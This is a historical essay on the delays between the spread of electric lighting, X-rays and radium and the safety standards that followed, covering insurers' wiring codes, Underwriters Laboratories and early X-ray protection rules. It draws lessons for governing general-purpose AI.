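# How long safety standards took after electricity, X-rays and radium came into wide use, and what this suggests for general-purpose AI

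## How to measure the delay between a technology's spread and its safety standards

Electric lighting, X-ray machines and radium products went on sale between about 1880 and 1920, and all three injured some of the people who made, sold or used them. Each eventually came under written safety standards, but at very different speeds. Insurers had rules for electric wiring before most homes had electricity, while limits on radium in the body and on X-ray machines in shoe shops came decades after sales began. This history interests people who work on general-purpose AI, meaning AI models that can do many kinds of task and are built into many companies' products. It offers some evidence on how long safety rules take to follow a popular technology, and on what prompts people to write them.

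The measured delay depends on which two events mark its start and end. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, a collection of case studies on hazards from asbestos to mad cow disease, counts from the first credible scientific warning to effective action by regulators. It found gaps of many years or decades, and in some cases of more than a century. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), from GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, measures only how long OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator, took to develop and issue a standard. Between 1981 and 2010 that ranged from 15 months to 19 years and averaged more than seven years. If a regulator ignored a credible warning for fifty years and then took two years to issue an effective standard, the delay would be 52 years by the first measure and two by the second.

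### Seven events to date

The history of almost any hazardous product includes seven events that can be dated. The right-hand column gives the dates for a fictional product, a foot-warming lamp that burns some of its owners.

| Event | What counts | Foot-warming lamp (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| First sale | Customers can buy the product | 1900 |
| First warning | The earliest published report that the technology had injured someone or could do so | 1910 |
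| First voluntary standard | Written safety rules from a profession, insurer or standards body, without the force of law | 1912 |
| Mass adoption | A large share of the relevant homes, shops, clinics or workers use the technology | 1920 |
| First numerical limit | A standard that states the permitted exposure in a measurable unit | 1925 |
| First binding rule | A law or regulation that an authority can enforce against those who break it | 1940 |
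| End of the dangerous practice | People stop doing the thing that caused the injuries | 1955 |

A delay means little unless it comes with the names of the events that start and end it. A defender of the lamp trade could correctly cite the two years between the first warning and the safety rules its engineers published, while a critic could correctly cite the 40 years the lamp was sold before any law applied to it. The delay from mass adoption to the voluntary standard is minus eight years, because the standard came first.

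Choosing the dates takes some judgement. Counting the earliest published report as the first warning sets a lower bar than the European Environment Agency's "credible" warning, and it tends to make delays look long. This rule can also be hard to apply. According to Lambert, in *Radiation*, a history of early warnings about X-rays and radioactivity, the New York dentist who first described "radium jaw" in the women who painted luminous watch dials blamed phosphorus for it. The dentist's report was certainly a warning about the job, but it is unclear whether it counts as a warning about radium. Measuring mass adoption requires a denominator, which might be homes for electric light, shops for the shoe-fitting machines and workers for radium paint. A numerical limit needs a unit, and Lambert says the lack of an agreed one hindered people who wanted X-ray standards until an international congress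 adopted the roentgen in 1928.

### How electric current starts fires and stops hearts

Voltage pushes electric current through a conductor, and resistance impedes it. By Ohm's law, the current in amperes (amps) equals the voltage divided by the resistance.

A wire heats up when it carries current, and the heat grows with the square of the current. *Ignition of Fires from Electrical Causes* (Babrauskas, 2023) gives a modern example of a PVC-insulated copper wire of about two square millimetres, rated at 15 amps. Its insulation would catch fire at 86 amps, or 5.7 times the rating, though experimental results range from about three to eight times. The other familiar cause of fires is arcing, in which current jumps across an air gap, for instance at a loose connection. An arc starts at over 6,000°C, far above the ignition temperature of any material, but it does not always start a fire. It can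 blow away the vapour from a nearby solid before the vapour gets hot enough to ignite, and at lower voltages it may go out. Babrauskas considers hot surfaces the likelier cause of ignition in solids. Wood ignites at about 250°C in the standard test, but may ignite at much lower temperatures after months or years of mild heating.

A fuse or circuit breaker protects well against an overloaded wire. If it cuts the power at 15 amps, the current in the wire never gets near 45 amps, the bottom of Babrauskas's range.

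A 15-amp fuse does almost nothing to protect a person from electric shock. *Worker Deaths by Electrocution* (1998), from NIOSH, the US government's workplace safety research institute, lists the effects of mains current passing through the chest. One milliamp (a thousandth of an amp) is barely perceptible. Above 16 milliamps, the average man cannot let go of what he has grasped. Twenty milliamps paralyse the muscles that work the lungs, and 100 can set off ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart muscle contracts without coordination and the brain soon runs out of oxygen. The current in a 7.5-watt lamp is enough to kill, and the fuse would let through 750 times the current that can stop someone breathing.

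Moisture often determines whether an electric shock is fatal. A dry body may have a resistance of 100,000 ohms, so 120 volts drive only about one milliamp through it. Wet or broken skin can lower the resistance to 1,000 ohms, which raises the current to 120 milliamps. A faulty lamp that gives its owner a tingle in a dry hallway can kill them in the bathroom. Rules that prevent wiring fires therefore leave most of the shock risk in place, and protection against shock developed separately and later.

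### Radiation from outside the body and from inside it

X-rays and the rays from radium are ionising radiation, which carries enough energy to knock electrons out of atoms and damages DNA in living tissue. *Radiation Effects and Sources* (2016), a guide from the United Nations Environment Programme, separates the results into early and delayed effects. A large dose that kills many cells in a short time causes early effects such as skin burns, hair loss or, at worst, death. These appear only above a threshold dose and get more severe as the dose rises. Delayed effects can occur when a cell survives with badly repaired DNA and passes the fault on each time it divides, which may eventually cause cancer. A larger dose raises the chance of cancer but not its severity.

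An X-ray tube is an external source whose rays pass through the body. Exposure ends when the operator switches the tube off, or drops sharply if the operator steps behind a lead screen. The most common form of radium gives off gamma rays, which also penetrate the body, and alpha particles, which a sheet of paper can stop. Alpha particles do little harm from outside the body, but inside it they reach living cells directly and can do much more damage than gamma rays for the same absorbed energy.

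About 80% of swallowed radium promptly leaves the body in the faeces, according to *Radium*, a reference page from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The other 20% enters the blood and collects mainly in the bones, where part of it stays for life. Radium-226 takes about 1,600 years to lose half its radioactivity, so what remains in the bones weakens very little over a lifetime.

External and internal exposure need different limits. For an external source, a standard can cap exposure per day or per week, and a worker who reaches the cap can stop and go home. Radium in the bones continues to expose the worker at home, so the useful measure is the body burden, the amount of radium in a living person's body. A limit on body burden has to be low enough to identify exposed workers early, because most of the radium already in their bones will stay there.

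### Latency

Latency is the time between exposure and the harm it causes. It is close to zero for electric shock and usually short for a wiring fire. According to UNEP's guide, leukaemia and bone cancer first appear within a few years of exposure, while most other cancers take at least ten years and often several decades.

The record for radium is unusually complete. *Radium in Humans* (Rowland, 1994) reviews US studies that covered 6,675 people with radium exposure, most of them dial workers. Bone sarcoma, a cancer of the bone, occurred in 85 of the 6,675. The earliest case appeared five years after first exposure. The latest appeared after 63 years, in a woman who started painting dials in 1918 and was diagnosed in 1981.

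Latency, the delay between exposure and illness, lengthens the time from first sale to first warning, even if everyone involved is alert and honest. Suppose a product gains 10,000 new customers a year and causes an illness that takes at least five years to appear. About 50,000 people will have used it before the first patient sees a doctor, and a ban that day would not undo the harm already done. The first case may also be weak evidence that the product is the cause. According to UNEP's guide, no type of cancer is caused only by radiation, and about four in ten people develop some cancer in their lifetime anyway. Researchers therefore usually have to compare groups of exposed and unexposed people to detect the effect.

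Latency can also mislead the people who write the standards. Lambert observes that the limits of the 1920s were meant to control radiation's immediate effects, and that the people who set them were apparently unaware that cancer would follow years later. A numerical limit can therefore arrive fairly early without being designed to prevent the delayed harm. The European Environment Agency's editors found the same order for asbestos and benzene as for radiation, with obvious acute harm first and chronic harm sometimes many decades later. They warned against treating this as a rule. Mad cow disease and the gases that damaged the ozone layer gave no acute warning.

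### Who writes a standard, and who can enforce it

An insurer can enforce its wiring rules by refusing fire cover, or charging more for it, when a building does not comply. This works well on a factory owner with a mortgage but has no effect on a householder who goes without insurance. Product certification also relies on commercial pressure. A laboratory tests a sample of an appliance and allows the maker to put the laboratory's mark on it. The laboratory can withdraw the mark, but unmarked appliances can still be sold unless shops, insurers or city inspectors refuse to accept them.

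Professional advice is weaker still. The Institute of Medicine's *History of Radiation Regulation in Medicine* (1996) recounts that for several decades after the discovery of X-rays, the people who worked with them relied mainly on their own professional societies' guidelines for protection. A doctor who ignored these early guidelines risked the disapproval of colleagues, and patients had no say in whether the doctor followed them. The international commission that grew out of those efforts and its American counterpart still only advise. In the United States, federal agencies and the states make the binding rules.

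A law is backed by inspectors and penalties, but a voluntary standard can become law in one place and remain advice in another, so the date of a first binding rule always applies to a particular place. The National Electrical Code, the main American set of wiring rules, is written by a private body, the National Fire Protection Association. *The National Electrical Code (NEC)*, from the American electrical-safety charity ESFI, explains that the code is not itself a law, but that state and local laws commonly require its use and a local authority then inspects for compliance. The association's *NEC Style Manual* (2020) calls for explicit wording partly because so many places enforce the text as law. Some places adopt the code with amendments, usually stricter ones, according to *Risky Business*, an article in the trade publication Electrical Contractor.

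The delay may also vary by building. NIOSH notes that OSHA's general electrical standards cover every installation in a workplace, whatever its age. A building code that applies only to new work, by contrast, can leave dangerous old wiring in use for another half century after the code bans it.

### Harm nobody knew of, and harm nobody had to prevent

A long delay between first sale and first binding rule can occur because nobody knows that the product does harm, or because people know but no one has a duty to act. These two causes call for opposite remedies.

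The European Environment Agency's editors distinguish between risk, where the possible outcomes and their probabilities are known, uncertainty, where only the outcomes are known, and ignorance, where nobody has thought of some of the outcomes. Before 1974, when scientists proposed how certain industrial gases could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, nobody could have given even a rough probability for an ozone hole. The editors call this societal ignorance and recommend research and more diverse technologies. In what they call institutional ignorance, somebody has the information but the officials who need it do not, and better communication can fix this. Officials can also keep themselves ignorant. British ministers reassured the public about mad cow disease by citing a lack of evidence when, on several crucial questions, nobody was looking for any.

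Lambert's examples belong to the second situation. Shops X-rayed children's feet to fit shoes, and beauty parlours removed hair with X-rays, long after doctors had reported X-ray burns. Lambert says these uses persisted because the law offered "only recommendations". More research on burns would have changed little, because nobody had the power to stop the shops.

The dated events allow a rough split of the delay. The time from first sale to first warning is mostly due to ignorance, and the time from first warning to first binding rule is mostly due to lack of control. For the foot-warming lamp, these periods lasted ten and thirty years. The split is imprecise because a first report rarely convinces everyone. Some early physicians blamed X-ray injuries on static electricity or the patient's own sensitivity, and a few denied the injuries altogether. Ignorance and lack of control can also overlap.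 In the 1920s, the X-ray burn was a known harm with weak controls, while exposure limits were set with little regard for the cancer that might follow a burn decades later.

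## Electric lighting fires and the insurers' wiring rules, 1879 to 1916

Electric light reached factories and public squares long before it reached most homes. In January 1879, according to Brush Electric History, the owners of a thread mill in Willimantic, Connecticut, installed one of the first Brush lighting systems and then invited politicians to watch two electric lights do the work of sixty gas burners. Brush's arc lamps ran an arc between two carbon rods, heating their tips white-hot. The carbon burned away as the lamp ran, shedding sparks and glowing fragments. Cotton lint collects throughout textile mills, so an open arc lamp above the machines was a fire hazard.

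The incandescent lamp that Thomas Edison introduced later that year sealed its glowing filament inside a glass bulb. It threw no sparks, and most of the fire risk moved to the wiring. Wires could overheat because of too many lamps, a loose joint, a short circuit (a path that lets current bypass the lamps) or damp. The Associated Factory Mutual Fire Insurance Companies' *Rules for Installing Electric Light and Power Apparatus* (1899) explained that shellacked cotton, then a common insulator, conducts electricity when wet. Current leaks along the damp path, heating it until the cotton chars or the metal melts. The bulb could also start a fire if stored goods lay against it for long enough.

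### Edison's denial and the New England mill fires

On 5 May 1881, the New York Post's *Fire from Electric Wires* described an accident that had alarmed the city's fire insurers. The next day Edison wrote to their association, the New York Board of Fire Underwriters, that his company's system was "absolutely free from any possible danger from fire", even next to the most inflammable material. O'Reilly's textbook *Electricity for the Entertainment Electrician & Technician* quotes the letter.

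Taken literally, this was false, and Edison's own work suggests that he knew it. Dini's *History of Residential Wiring* quotes an Edison patent for a conductor with a fireproof covering, in case the wire accidentally became red-hot. Eight years after the letter, Edison described in *The Dangers of Electric Lighting* a short circuit at only 110 volts that had melted wires and iron tubing. A charitable reading is that he thought his precautions were good enough. He also had a commercial reason to distance his lamps from arc lamps. In January 1882 an Edison Electric Light Co bulletin complained that arc-light fires had prejudiced insurers, and that the company would suffer for it until experience proved its own system better.

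The best-known figure from this period, for fires in New England's mills, comes in several versions. *125 and Counting* (Earley, 2021), a short history by a former secretary of the committee that writes the American wiring code, reports electrical fires in 23 of the 65 mills insured there by the Factory Mutuals, which were insurance companies owned by the mill owners they covered. A commercial web page by FormLink Systems quotes an 1881 document about 65 electric lighting installations that "were followed by 23 fires in six months", and credits the quotation to a 1946 trade-magazine article by Allen Coggeshall. O'Reilly's textbook reports at least 23 electrical fires in New England by the end of 1881 but doesn't give the number of mills.

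The figure can be traced back only to Coggeshall's article, not to an insurer's own record. The 1881 wording is probably more accurate than Earley's. The Factory Mutuals insured far more than 65 mills. Atkinson, president of one of these companies, the Boston Manufacturers Mutual, wrote in his memoir *The Prevention of Loss by Fire* (1900) that his company alone had 110 members by 1851. So 65 is more likely to be the number of mills with electric light. That would mean roughly one fire for every three installations within half a year, though there is no record of how large the fires were or how many the wiring caused. Some people also had an interest in publicising the fires. In an essay of March 1883, Edison accused the gas companies of distributing throughout New York an anonymous pamphlet about electrical fires.

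### The seven New York rules

On 19 October 1881, five months after Edison's letter, the New York Board adopted a standard for electric wires and lamps. Mike Holt Enterprises' *NEC* (1999) reproduces it as seven rules. The New York Board of Fire Underwriters' *Text of 1881 "Code"* divides nearly the same wording into five numbered items.

| Rule | What the installer had to do | What this prevented |
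|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use wire with 50% more conductivity than the lights need | Overheated wires |
| 2 | Insulate all wires thoroughly and coat them twice | Current leaking into other wires, metal or damp wood |
| 3 | Fix wires to non-conducting supports, 2½ inches apart for incandescent lamps and 8 inches for arc lamps, and 8 inches from other wires and metal; leave them easy to inspect | Short circuits where insulation failed, and faults that nobody could see |
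| 4 | Keep wires off metal where they pass through walls and floors | Short circuits inside the structure |
| 5 | Enclose arc lamps in glass globes with closed bottoms, and add spark arresters in mills and shop windows | Sparks and hot carbon falling on goods |
| 6 | Insulate the metal frames of chandeliers like wires | Current passing into the fixture |
| 7 | Fit a shut-off where an outside supply enters the building, and turn the supply off when the lights are not in use | Faults in empty buildings, and live wires during a fire |

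The first rule gave a building's wiring some room for error. Suppose a shop wants 40 lamps that draw 0.75 amps each, or 30 amps in total, and its electrician calculates the thinnest copper wire that can safely carry that current. Conductivity is proportional to the wire's cross-section, so the rule calls for 1.5 times as much copper. At 30 amps, the thicker wire produces a third less heat per metre and has about 22% more surface from which to lose it. It could carry roughly 41 amps before it ran as hot as the thinner wire would at 30, so the shopkeeper could add 14 lamps without anyone recalculating the wiring. O'Reilly's textbook describes this rule as 50% extra current capacity, but a wire with 50% more conductivity gains only about 36%.

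The extra copper did nothing to stop a short circuit, which can draw many times the normal current. A fuse would have cut the power, but none of the seven rules called for one. The insurers could have asked for fuses. Sciensity (2013), a blog that reprints an early history of Edison's work, says that several of Edison's first lighting inventions were devices to prevent fires from excess current.

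According to the same history, Edison and his associates helped the insurers study the problem, as did other lighting companies. The company that had denied any danger in May was advising on the rules by the autumn. The insurers had few other people to ask. In November 1881 Payne wrote to Edison on the notepaper of a California insurance company, explaining that he was due to lecture other insurers on the hazards of electric lighting and knew nothing about it. Edison offered him whatever information he needed.

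According to Sciensity, the New York Board adopted its rules on 12 January 1882. The October text allowed for future additions, so the January date may be that of an expanded version.

### How insurers enforced rules without a law

The New York Board required an application before anyone used electric light in a building it covered. The applicant had to state the number and kind of lamps and where the electricity came from, and supply an estimate of the current from a "known electrician". The Board also asked for at least three feet of the wire, with the electrician's certificate stating how much current it could carry.

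An owner who ignored the insurers could lose all fire insurance. In August 1883, the morning after a fire at Edison's premises in New York, the New York Board of Fire Underwriters recommended that every insurance company cancel its policies there. The Board objected to chimneys and heaps of waste, not wiring. Edison wrote in the margin of the Board's letter that he was doing what it asked.

Insurers' approval was also worth money to manufacturers. In May 1883 Edison wrote to William A. Anderson asking for a statement that the underwriters knew of no recorded fire caused by the Edison system. He wanted to print it in the company's catalogue. Two days later he accepted that one of the underwriters' rules made this impossible, but thought they should repeal it.

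The Factory Mutuals had the strongest means of enforcement. The mill owners who bought the policies also owned the companies and shared the losses, so one careless mill cost all the others money. When Atkinson became president of the Boston company in 1878, he cancelled a large amount of insurance on mills that could not reach a proper standard, and set up quarterly inspections. He then sorted the company's past losses into ten classes of risk. Claims had used up over 60% of the premiums in one class and only 10% in another. He raised rates on the bad classes and lowered them slightly on some good ones. He named electricity among the new hazards the companies had to anticipate.

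By 1899 the Factory Mutuals were also using contracts. They published a list of approved electrical fittings, revised it every quarter, and told mill owners not to use unlisted fittings without special approval. They also drafted a clause for mill owners' contracts with electricians, requiring the electrician to follow the national code and use only listed fittings. An electrician who did not comply was then in breach of contract, though no law required the work to meet the code. The National Board of Fire Underwriters, the insurers' national body, published a similar list for electricians in general, according to the handbook *Optic Projection*.

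This worked less well on people who hid their work. In 1896 William Brophy, of Boston's wire department, said that the city's legitimate electricians were ready to do the job properly. He blamed others who undercut them, often lacked the necessary skill, and didn't tell the insurers or the city about their work.

### From city rules to one national code

The National Board adopted the New York rules in 1882, and Boston's insurers issued a similar set a month later, according to Mike Holt Enterprises, which draws on a 1950 account by an underwriters' official. Uniform rules took another 15 years, partly because of a quarrel over who should write them.

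Brophy gave this account to the National Conference on Standard Electrical Rules in March 1896. In 1890 the National Electric Light Association, the lighting companies' trade body, invited insurers to write a common code. Fourteen insurance organisations, representing at least a hundred companies, met the main manufacturers at Cape May, New Jersey, and formed a joint bureau. Its committee finished a code the following year, and insurers' associations around the country accepted it. The bureau's president never called another meeting. Insurers revised the rules without the lighting companies, and in 1893 their inspectors published their own national code.

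The conference minutes cast doubt on Earley's count of five incompatible American codes by 1896. Delegates had five sets of rules in front of them, but their pamphlet appears to have contained three American codes (the lighting companies', the National Board's and the Factory Mutuals') and two British ones. Cities such as Pittsburgh had also printed rules, so the count depends on what qualifies as a separate code.

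For the same thick copper wire, size 0000, the lighting companies and the Factory Mutuals allowed 175 amps, while the National Board allowed 218. Arthur Kennelly, an engineer whose measurements the tables were based on, explained that the lower figure came from a British rule of 1888, which in effect let the wire get no more than 18°F hotter than its surroundings. The National Board's figure allowed about 25°F. Kennelly's own test of safety was whether a person could keep a bare hand closed around the wire on a summer day, which allowed a rise of 36°F. Installers had objected to the strictest limit because it made them buy more copper.

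Almost everyone at the meeting had reason to want a single code. The president of the lighting association said that his members often had to throw out large stocks of material when the rules changed. Insurers wanted the industry to cooperate. A telegraph company's delegate warned against going too far, because costly standards would "stagnate the whole business". He thought the Board of Trade, the British government department that regulated electricity supply, had done this in London. The delegates allowed manufacturers to attend and speak in future but gave them no vote on the rules.

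A committee of seven, including three members from insurance bodies, wrote a draft and sent it to 1,200 people in the United States and Europe for comment. Delegates from nine national bodies of engineers, architects, fire chiefs, insurers, street railways and lighting companies backed the result, the National Board of Fire Underwriters' *National Electrical Code* of 1897. It set the limit for 0000 wire at 210 amps with rubber insulation and 312 with weatherproof insulation. According to a note, the lower figure was meant to stop heat from gradually spoiling the rubber, not to stop the wire from setting it alight. The code also kept the idea of spare capacity. The wires to a motor had to carry at least 50% more current than the motor's rating, so a 20-amp motor needed wiring for 30 amps.

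Some places already backed their wiring rules with law. By 1896 Massachusetts required every city to appoint an inspector of wires, and Pittsburgh had inspection ordinances. Morris Mead, who ran Pittsburgh's electricity bureau, told the conference that the rules should not rest on "Please, will you". In Pittsburgh, anyone who broke the city's wiring rules faced its law officers as well as an insurer.

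### Underwriters Laboratories and who paid for its tests

Wiring rules are of limited use if the switches and sockets are bad. Underwriters Laboratories came to test them. *Engineering Progress* (2016) is the company's authorised history, so its praise of the company calls for some caution. The company's founder, William Merrill, was a young electrical engineer who inspected buildings for Boston's fire insurers. He proposed a system for testing equipment before it went on sale, but his employers turned him down.

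Merrill's chance came at the Chicago World's Fair of 1893. The organisers had run miles of new wiring through buildings clad in plaster and jute, and in 1892 the insurers considered refusing cover. They hired him to inspect the site, and wrote the policies at least partly because of his work. Afterwards the insurers and some equipment manufacturers backed him in setting up a testing bureau in Chicago. He signed its first report on 24 March 1894, on an asbestos paper that its maker called fireproof and non-absorbent. Merrill found that it was fireproof but could not count as non-absorbent or as an insulator.

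The National Board soon began to contribute. In 1895 Merrill and a few assistants completed 75 tests on a budget of $3,000, or $40 a test. The bureau later became Underwriters Laboratories (UL), and in 1906 it began issuing labels for products that passed its tests. UL's inspectors visited factories and retested the goods, because a manufacturer could submit a good sample and then sell something worse.

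In 1917 UL separated its finances from the National Board's and relied on manufacturers' fees. By then a manufacturer paid for a test whether or not its product passed, which removed the most obvious incentive to pass everything. About half the products failed. UL also refused to act as a paid consultant to manufacturers whose products had failed, and it let outside experts with no business interest in the outcome review its findings. UL issued 50 million labels in 1915 and 50 million a month by 1923.

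Fire insurers paid for fire safety and had much less reason to look for other harms. *Engineering Progress* acknowledges that UL and the National Board helped make asbestos popular in homes and schools. Asbestos stops flames, so it reduced the insurers' claims. It also causes fatal lung disease, usually decades after someone inhales it, but fire policies do not cover that disease.

### Britain's rules of 1882

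British insurers acted at almost the same time as the Americans. In February 1882, the Phoenix Fire Office published a report by its engineer, Musgrave Heaphy, with a set of wiring rules as an appendix, according to the IET's *A brief history of the IEE Wiring Regulations*. The IET's predecessor, a society of engineers, followed with the next set in June.

The Society of Telegraph Engineers and of Electricians commissioned the June 1882 rules itself, although some accounts say Parliament asked for them. The heading of its *Rules and Regulations for the prevention of Fire Risks* presents them as recommendations of the Society's Council, based on the report of a committee that the Council had appointed on 11 May 1882. Parliament may have been given the credit because it passed an Electric Lighting Act that August. The rules are dated 21 June, 41 days after the committee was appointed, which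 matches the IET's account of six weeks' work. The IET also gives 11 May as the publication date, but that must be a mistake for the day the work began. The IET counts 19 rules, while a surviving copy has 21.

The committee included the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, and manufacturers of electrical equipment such as R. E. Crompton and Alexander Siemens. It thought the main danger was the ignorance and inexperience of the people who supplied and fitted the equipment. Its rules went further than New York's by calling for fuses, which the committee considered "of the very essence of safety", and by setting a maximum temperature of 150°F (66°C) for any conductor. The committee also told installers to protect wires from rats and mice, and ended the rules with a short part on electric shock. The rules called for incombustible fuse cases, which was good advice. EC&M's *The 1900s (1901-1909)*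 repeats an American fire report of 1903–04 in which the flash from an open fuse in a stable set fire to dust.

The society could not make anyone follow its rules. Insurers did not recognise its authority and kept their own rules, as did many consulting engineers, and by 1899 Britain had at least 26 sets. A contractor wiring a house might have to satisfy both the electricity supplier's rules and those of the householder's insurer. Acceptance grew slowly as the engineers' institution gained standing, and by the seventh edition, in 1916, over 50 insurers had adopted its rules as their standard. Britain took 34 years to get from the engineers' first rules to broad agreement on them, while the United States took 16 years to get from the New York rules to the joint code. British home wiring did not come under the Building Regulations until 2005.

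### When homes got electricity

In 1882 most British houses still used candles or gas. According to the Census Bureau's historical statistics, 8% of American homes had electric service in 1907, ten years after the joint code. The table gives later figures, with the year in brackets where it differs from the first column. The British figures are historians' estimates and are rougher.

| Year | US homes with electricity | British homes with electricity |
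|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 16% (1912) | about 2% |
| 1920 | 35% | about 12% (1921) |
| 1930 | 68% | about 32% (1931) |
| 1940 | 79% | about 65% (1938) |
| 1950 | 94% | about 86% (1951) |

If mass adoption means that half of all homes had electricity, the United States reached it in about 1925 and Britain in the mid-1930s. The first voluntary standard came about 44 years earlier in the United States and more than 50 years earlier in Britain. Even the slow British agreement of 1916 came about two decades before mass adoption there.

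Measuring adoption by homes makes the rules look earlier than they were, however. The insurers of 1881 were worried about mills, shops and theatres, where the rules came after the first installations and the first fires. Homes were wired late enough to benefit from what the insurers had learned. According to Dini, the earliest common system of house wiring kept exposed wires at least 2½ inches apart, the same distance the New York Board had set for incandescent lighting in 1881.

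## X-ray injuries and the first exposure limits, 1896 to 1934

Safety rules for electric light came decades before most homes had it. Doctors, however, began using X-rays within weeks of hearing about them, and no professional body published rules for using them safely until 17 years later.

Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in late 1895, and by the end of the first week of January 1896 newspapers had reported the discovery across Europe and the United States. Many laboratories already owned the equipment, which was a glass tube with most of the air pumped out and a coil to supply a high voltage. Serwer (1976), in *The Rise of Radiation Protection*, puts the cost of a basic set at about £30. Well before 1900, surgeons wanted an X-ray picture before many kinds of operation. Nobody counted the machines, but Serwer guesses that Austria, England, France, Germany and the United States each had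 at least several hundred diagnostic sets by 1900. That makes 1900 a reasonable date for mass adoption in hospitals, though the exact share of hospitals with a set is unknown.

### Injuries in the first year

According to Serwer, the first warning of X-ray injury was probably a report by J. Daniel, of the physics laboratory at Vanderbilt University, which *Science* printed on 10 April 1896. Many more reports followed within months. Patients lost hair, their skin reddened, and some developed sores like third-degree burns. The damage often appeared days or weeks after the exposure, but always on the part of the body that had been near the tube.

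According to Lambert, the American physicist Elihu Thomson tested the danger of X-rays by putting the little finger of his left hand in the direct beam over several days. The beam severely damaged the finger, and Thomson warned others against overexposure, "or there may be cause for regret when too late". Thomas Edison, who was also experimenting with X-rays, published a caution the same year. It came too late for his assistant Clarence Dally, who developed severe radiation burns, lost an arm to amputation and died in 1904.

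As early as 1896, Wolfram Fuchs in Chicago told operators to keep exposures short and the tube at least 30 cm from the body, according to Malone's *X-rays for medical imaging*. But many operators took no precautions. They judged how penetrating a tube's rays were by holding a hand in front of it and looking at the bones on a fluorescent screen. They knew this gave them sores, but most thought X-rays were useful enough to justify it. In February 1901 the Boston surgeon E. A. Codman published an article called "No Practical Danger from the X-ray". Serwer cites it as the source for the figure of 8,000 exposures already made at one American hospital.

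Because X-rays made hair fall out and skin peel, dermatologists tried using them to remove unwanted hair and to treat eczema and tuberculosis of the skin, in some cases successfully.

### Blaming static electricity, or the patient

Doctors who did worry about burns often wrongly blamed static electricity. The high voltage created static around the X-ray tube, and operators placed the tube within inches of the patient, close enough for faint sparks to jump to the skin. Many early X-ray practitioners had treated patients with electric currents, so an electrical explanation came naturally to them. Serwer finds that this was the dominant view among medical practitioners through 1900 and that it lasted several more years.

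Doctors who blamed the burns on electric charge had some evidence. Moving the tube further away often prevented burns, and some doctors reported that a grounded aluminium sheet protected the patient. But both observations fit equally well with the correct explanation, that the X-rays themselves caused the burns. X-rays weaken with the square of the distance, so moving a tube from 10 cm to 30 cm cuts the exposure to a ninth. Aluminium absorbs some of the least penetrating rays, which deposit most of their energy in the skin, but it lets most of the harder rays through. Lead would have stopped far more of them, but some doctors who were trying to protect their patients avoided it because they thought that, unless grounded, it would concentrate the harmful charge near the patient.

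A simple experiment could show whether static electricity or X-rays caused the burns. The experimenter covers part of a finger with ungrounded lead and another part with grounded aluminium, then exposes the finger to the tube. The skin under the aluminium escapes injury if static electricity is the cause, and the skin under the lead does if X-rays are. By 1898 several people had done this experiment or a similar one, and the results clearly contradicted the electrical theory. Few doctors changed their minds. They gave more weight to the experience of many clinics than to a laboratory experiment on one or two people, and the new X-ray journals collected case reports instead. The journals' surveys, finished by 1899, did not settle the question. Defenders of the electrical theory also insisted that anyone who blamed X-rays must first rule out every other possible cause, including ultraviolet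 light, ozone and metal particles from the tube.

Other doctors blamed the injuries on unusually sensitive patients, because people seemed to react very differently to the same treatment. But a tube's X-ray output varied, because its vacuum changed as it warmed up and aged. Hardly anyone in medicine measured the output, so doctors could easily mistake a patient who had received several times the usual exposure for a sensitive one.

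By the end of 1902, most professional opinion had turned against aluminium and tin shields. Researchers reported in 1902 and 1903 that X-rays could also cause sterility, changes in the blood, and cancer. In 1903 the German radiologist Heinrich Albers-Schönberg published protective rules for radiologists, including a warning against testing tubes with the hand. The rules were only his advice, and colleagues could ignore them. In 1899 the New York journalist John Dennis had proposed that states license X-ray operators and make it a crime to injure a patient. Lambert notes that many decades passed before anyone acted on this proposal.

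### Rollins and the seven-minute plate

William Rollins, a Boston dentist who had also studied medicine at Harvard, made the most thorough early proposals. Lambert credits him with more than 200 papers between 1900 and 1904. Rollins wanted operators to enclose the tube in a protective housing, narrow the beam to the part of the body being examined, and wear leaded-glass goggles.

Rollins also proposed a test of the housing. The operator put a photographic plate outside it and ran the tube for seven minutes. X-rays darken a plate much as light does, so if the plate did not fog, the shielding counted as adequate.

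Any clinic with a darkroom could do this test, which needed no agreed unit of radiation. But the result depended on the plate's sensitivity and its distance from the tube, so a clinic could pass by choosing a slower plate. The test also didn't show how long it was safe to work. If a doctor ran a tube for ten minutes a day and a technician ran one for six hours, with identical housings that both passed the test, the technician would receive 36 times the exposure. Lambert describes Rollins as the first to suggest a tolerance dose, which is fair if the term includes a pass mark with no number attached.

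Rollins's experiments on animals showed that X-rays could harm a foetus, and he warned doctors against X-raying pregnant women's pelvises. The profession largely ignored him. In 1958 the British epidemiologist Alice Stewart published evidence linking these X-rays to leukaemia in children, which medical authorities at first rejected.

### Why the rules came in 1913, 1915 and 1921

Rollins had good ideas but no organisation behind him. Serwer argues that radiologists wrote protective rules mainly when they thought the courts, newspapers or insurance companies threatened their profession. Without such a threat, they were slow to act even though they suffered much of the harm themselves. The evidence fits this argument reasonably well.

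In 1913 the German Röntgen Society issued the first professional rules, which filled a single page. According to the Institute of Medicine, the society cited the deaths of radiologists as a reason for them. This is the simplest of the triggers for safety rules, because the members were protecting themselves and their colleagues.

Britain's Röntgen Society followed in 1915. According to Meinhold's *The Evolution of Radiation Protection*, it did so because X-rays were in wide use and people without medical qualifications were operating them. Photographers, electricians and glassblowers had gone into the X-ray business in the 1890s because they could keep a tube running, which many doctors could not. The guidance of this period required an experienced, medically qualified person in charge, an enclosed tube and a check that commercial shields stopped the rays. It also told operators not to test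 tubes with their hands. Requiring a medically qualified person in charge protected patients and shut out the doctors' competitors, and it is hard to say which mattered more.

Ironside Bruce, a leading British radiologist, died in March 1921, and people attributed his death to radiation. Newspapers asked whether X-ray tubes had adequate shielding. The Röntgen Society replied that the press was better at "lurid journalise" than at science. But that same year, a new British X-Ray and Radium Protection Committee published detailed recommendations.

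Meinhold does not mention Bruce. He lists the causes as the radium trade, wartime experience and the Coolidge tube, a more reliable X-ray tube from 1913 with a heated metal filament. Lambert says the Coolidge tube greatly reduced doses to patients and staff, which makes it a slightly odd reason for new rules, though presumably it also made X-rays easier to produce and more widely used. The war certainly exposed many people. Malone cites an estimate that the French field services organised by Marie Curie examined over a million wounded soldiers, and many of the staff were injured by overexposure. These developments gave the committee plenty to write about, but they had been building up for years, so Bruce's death and the press reports better explain why it wrote in 1921.

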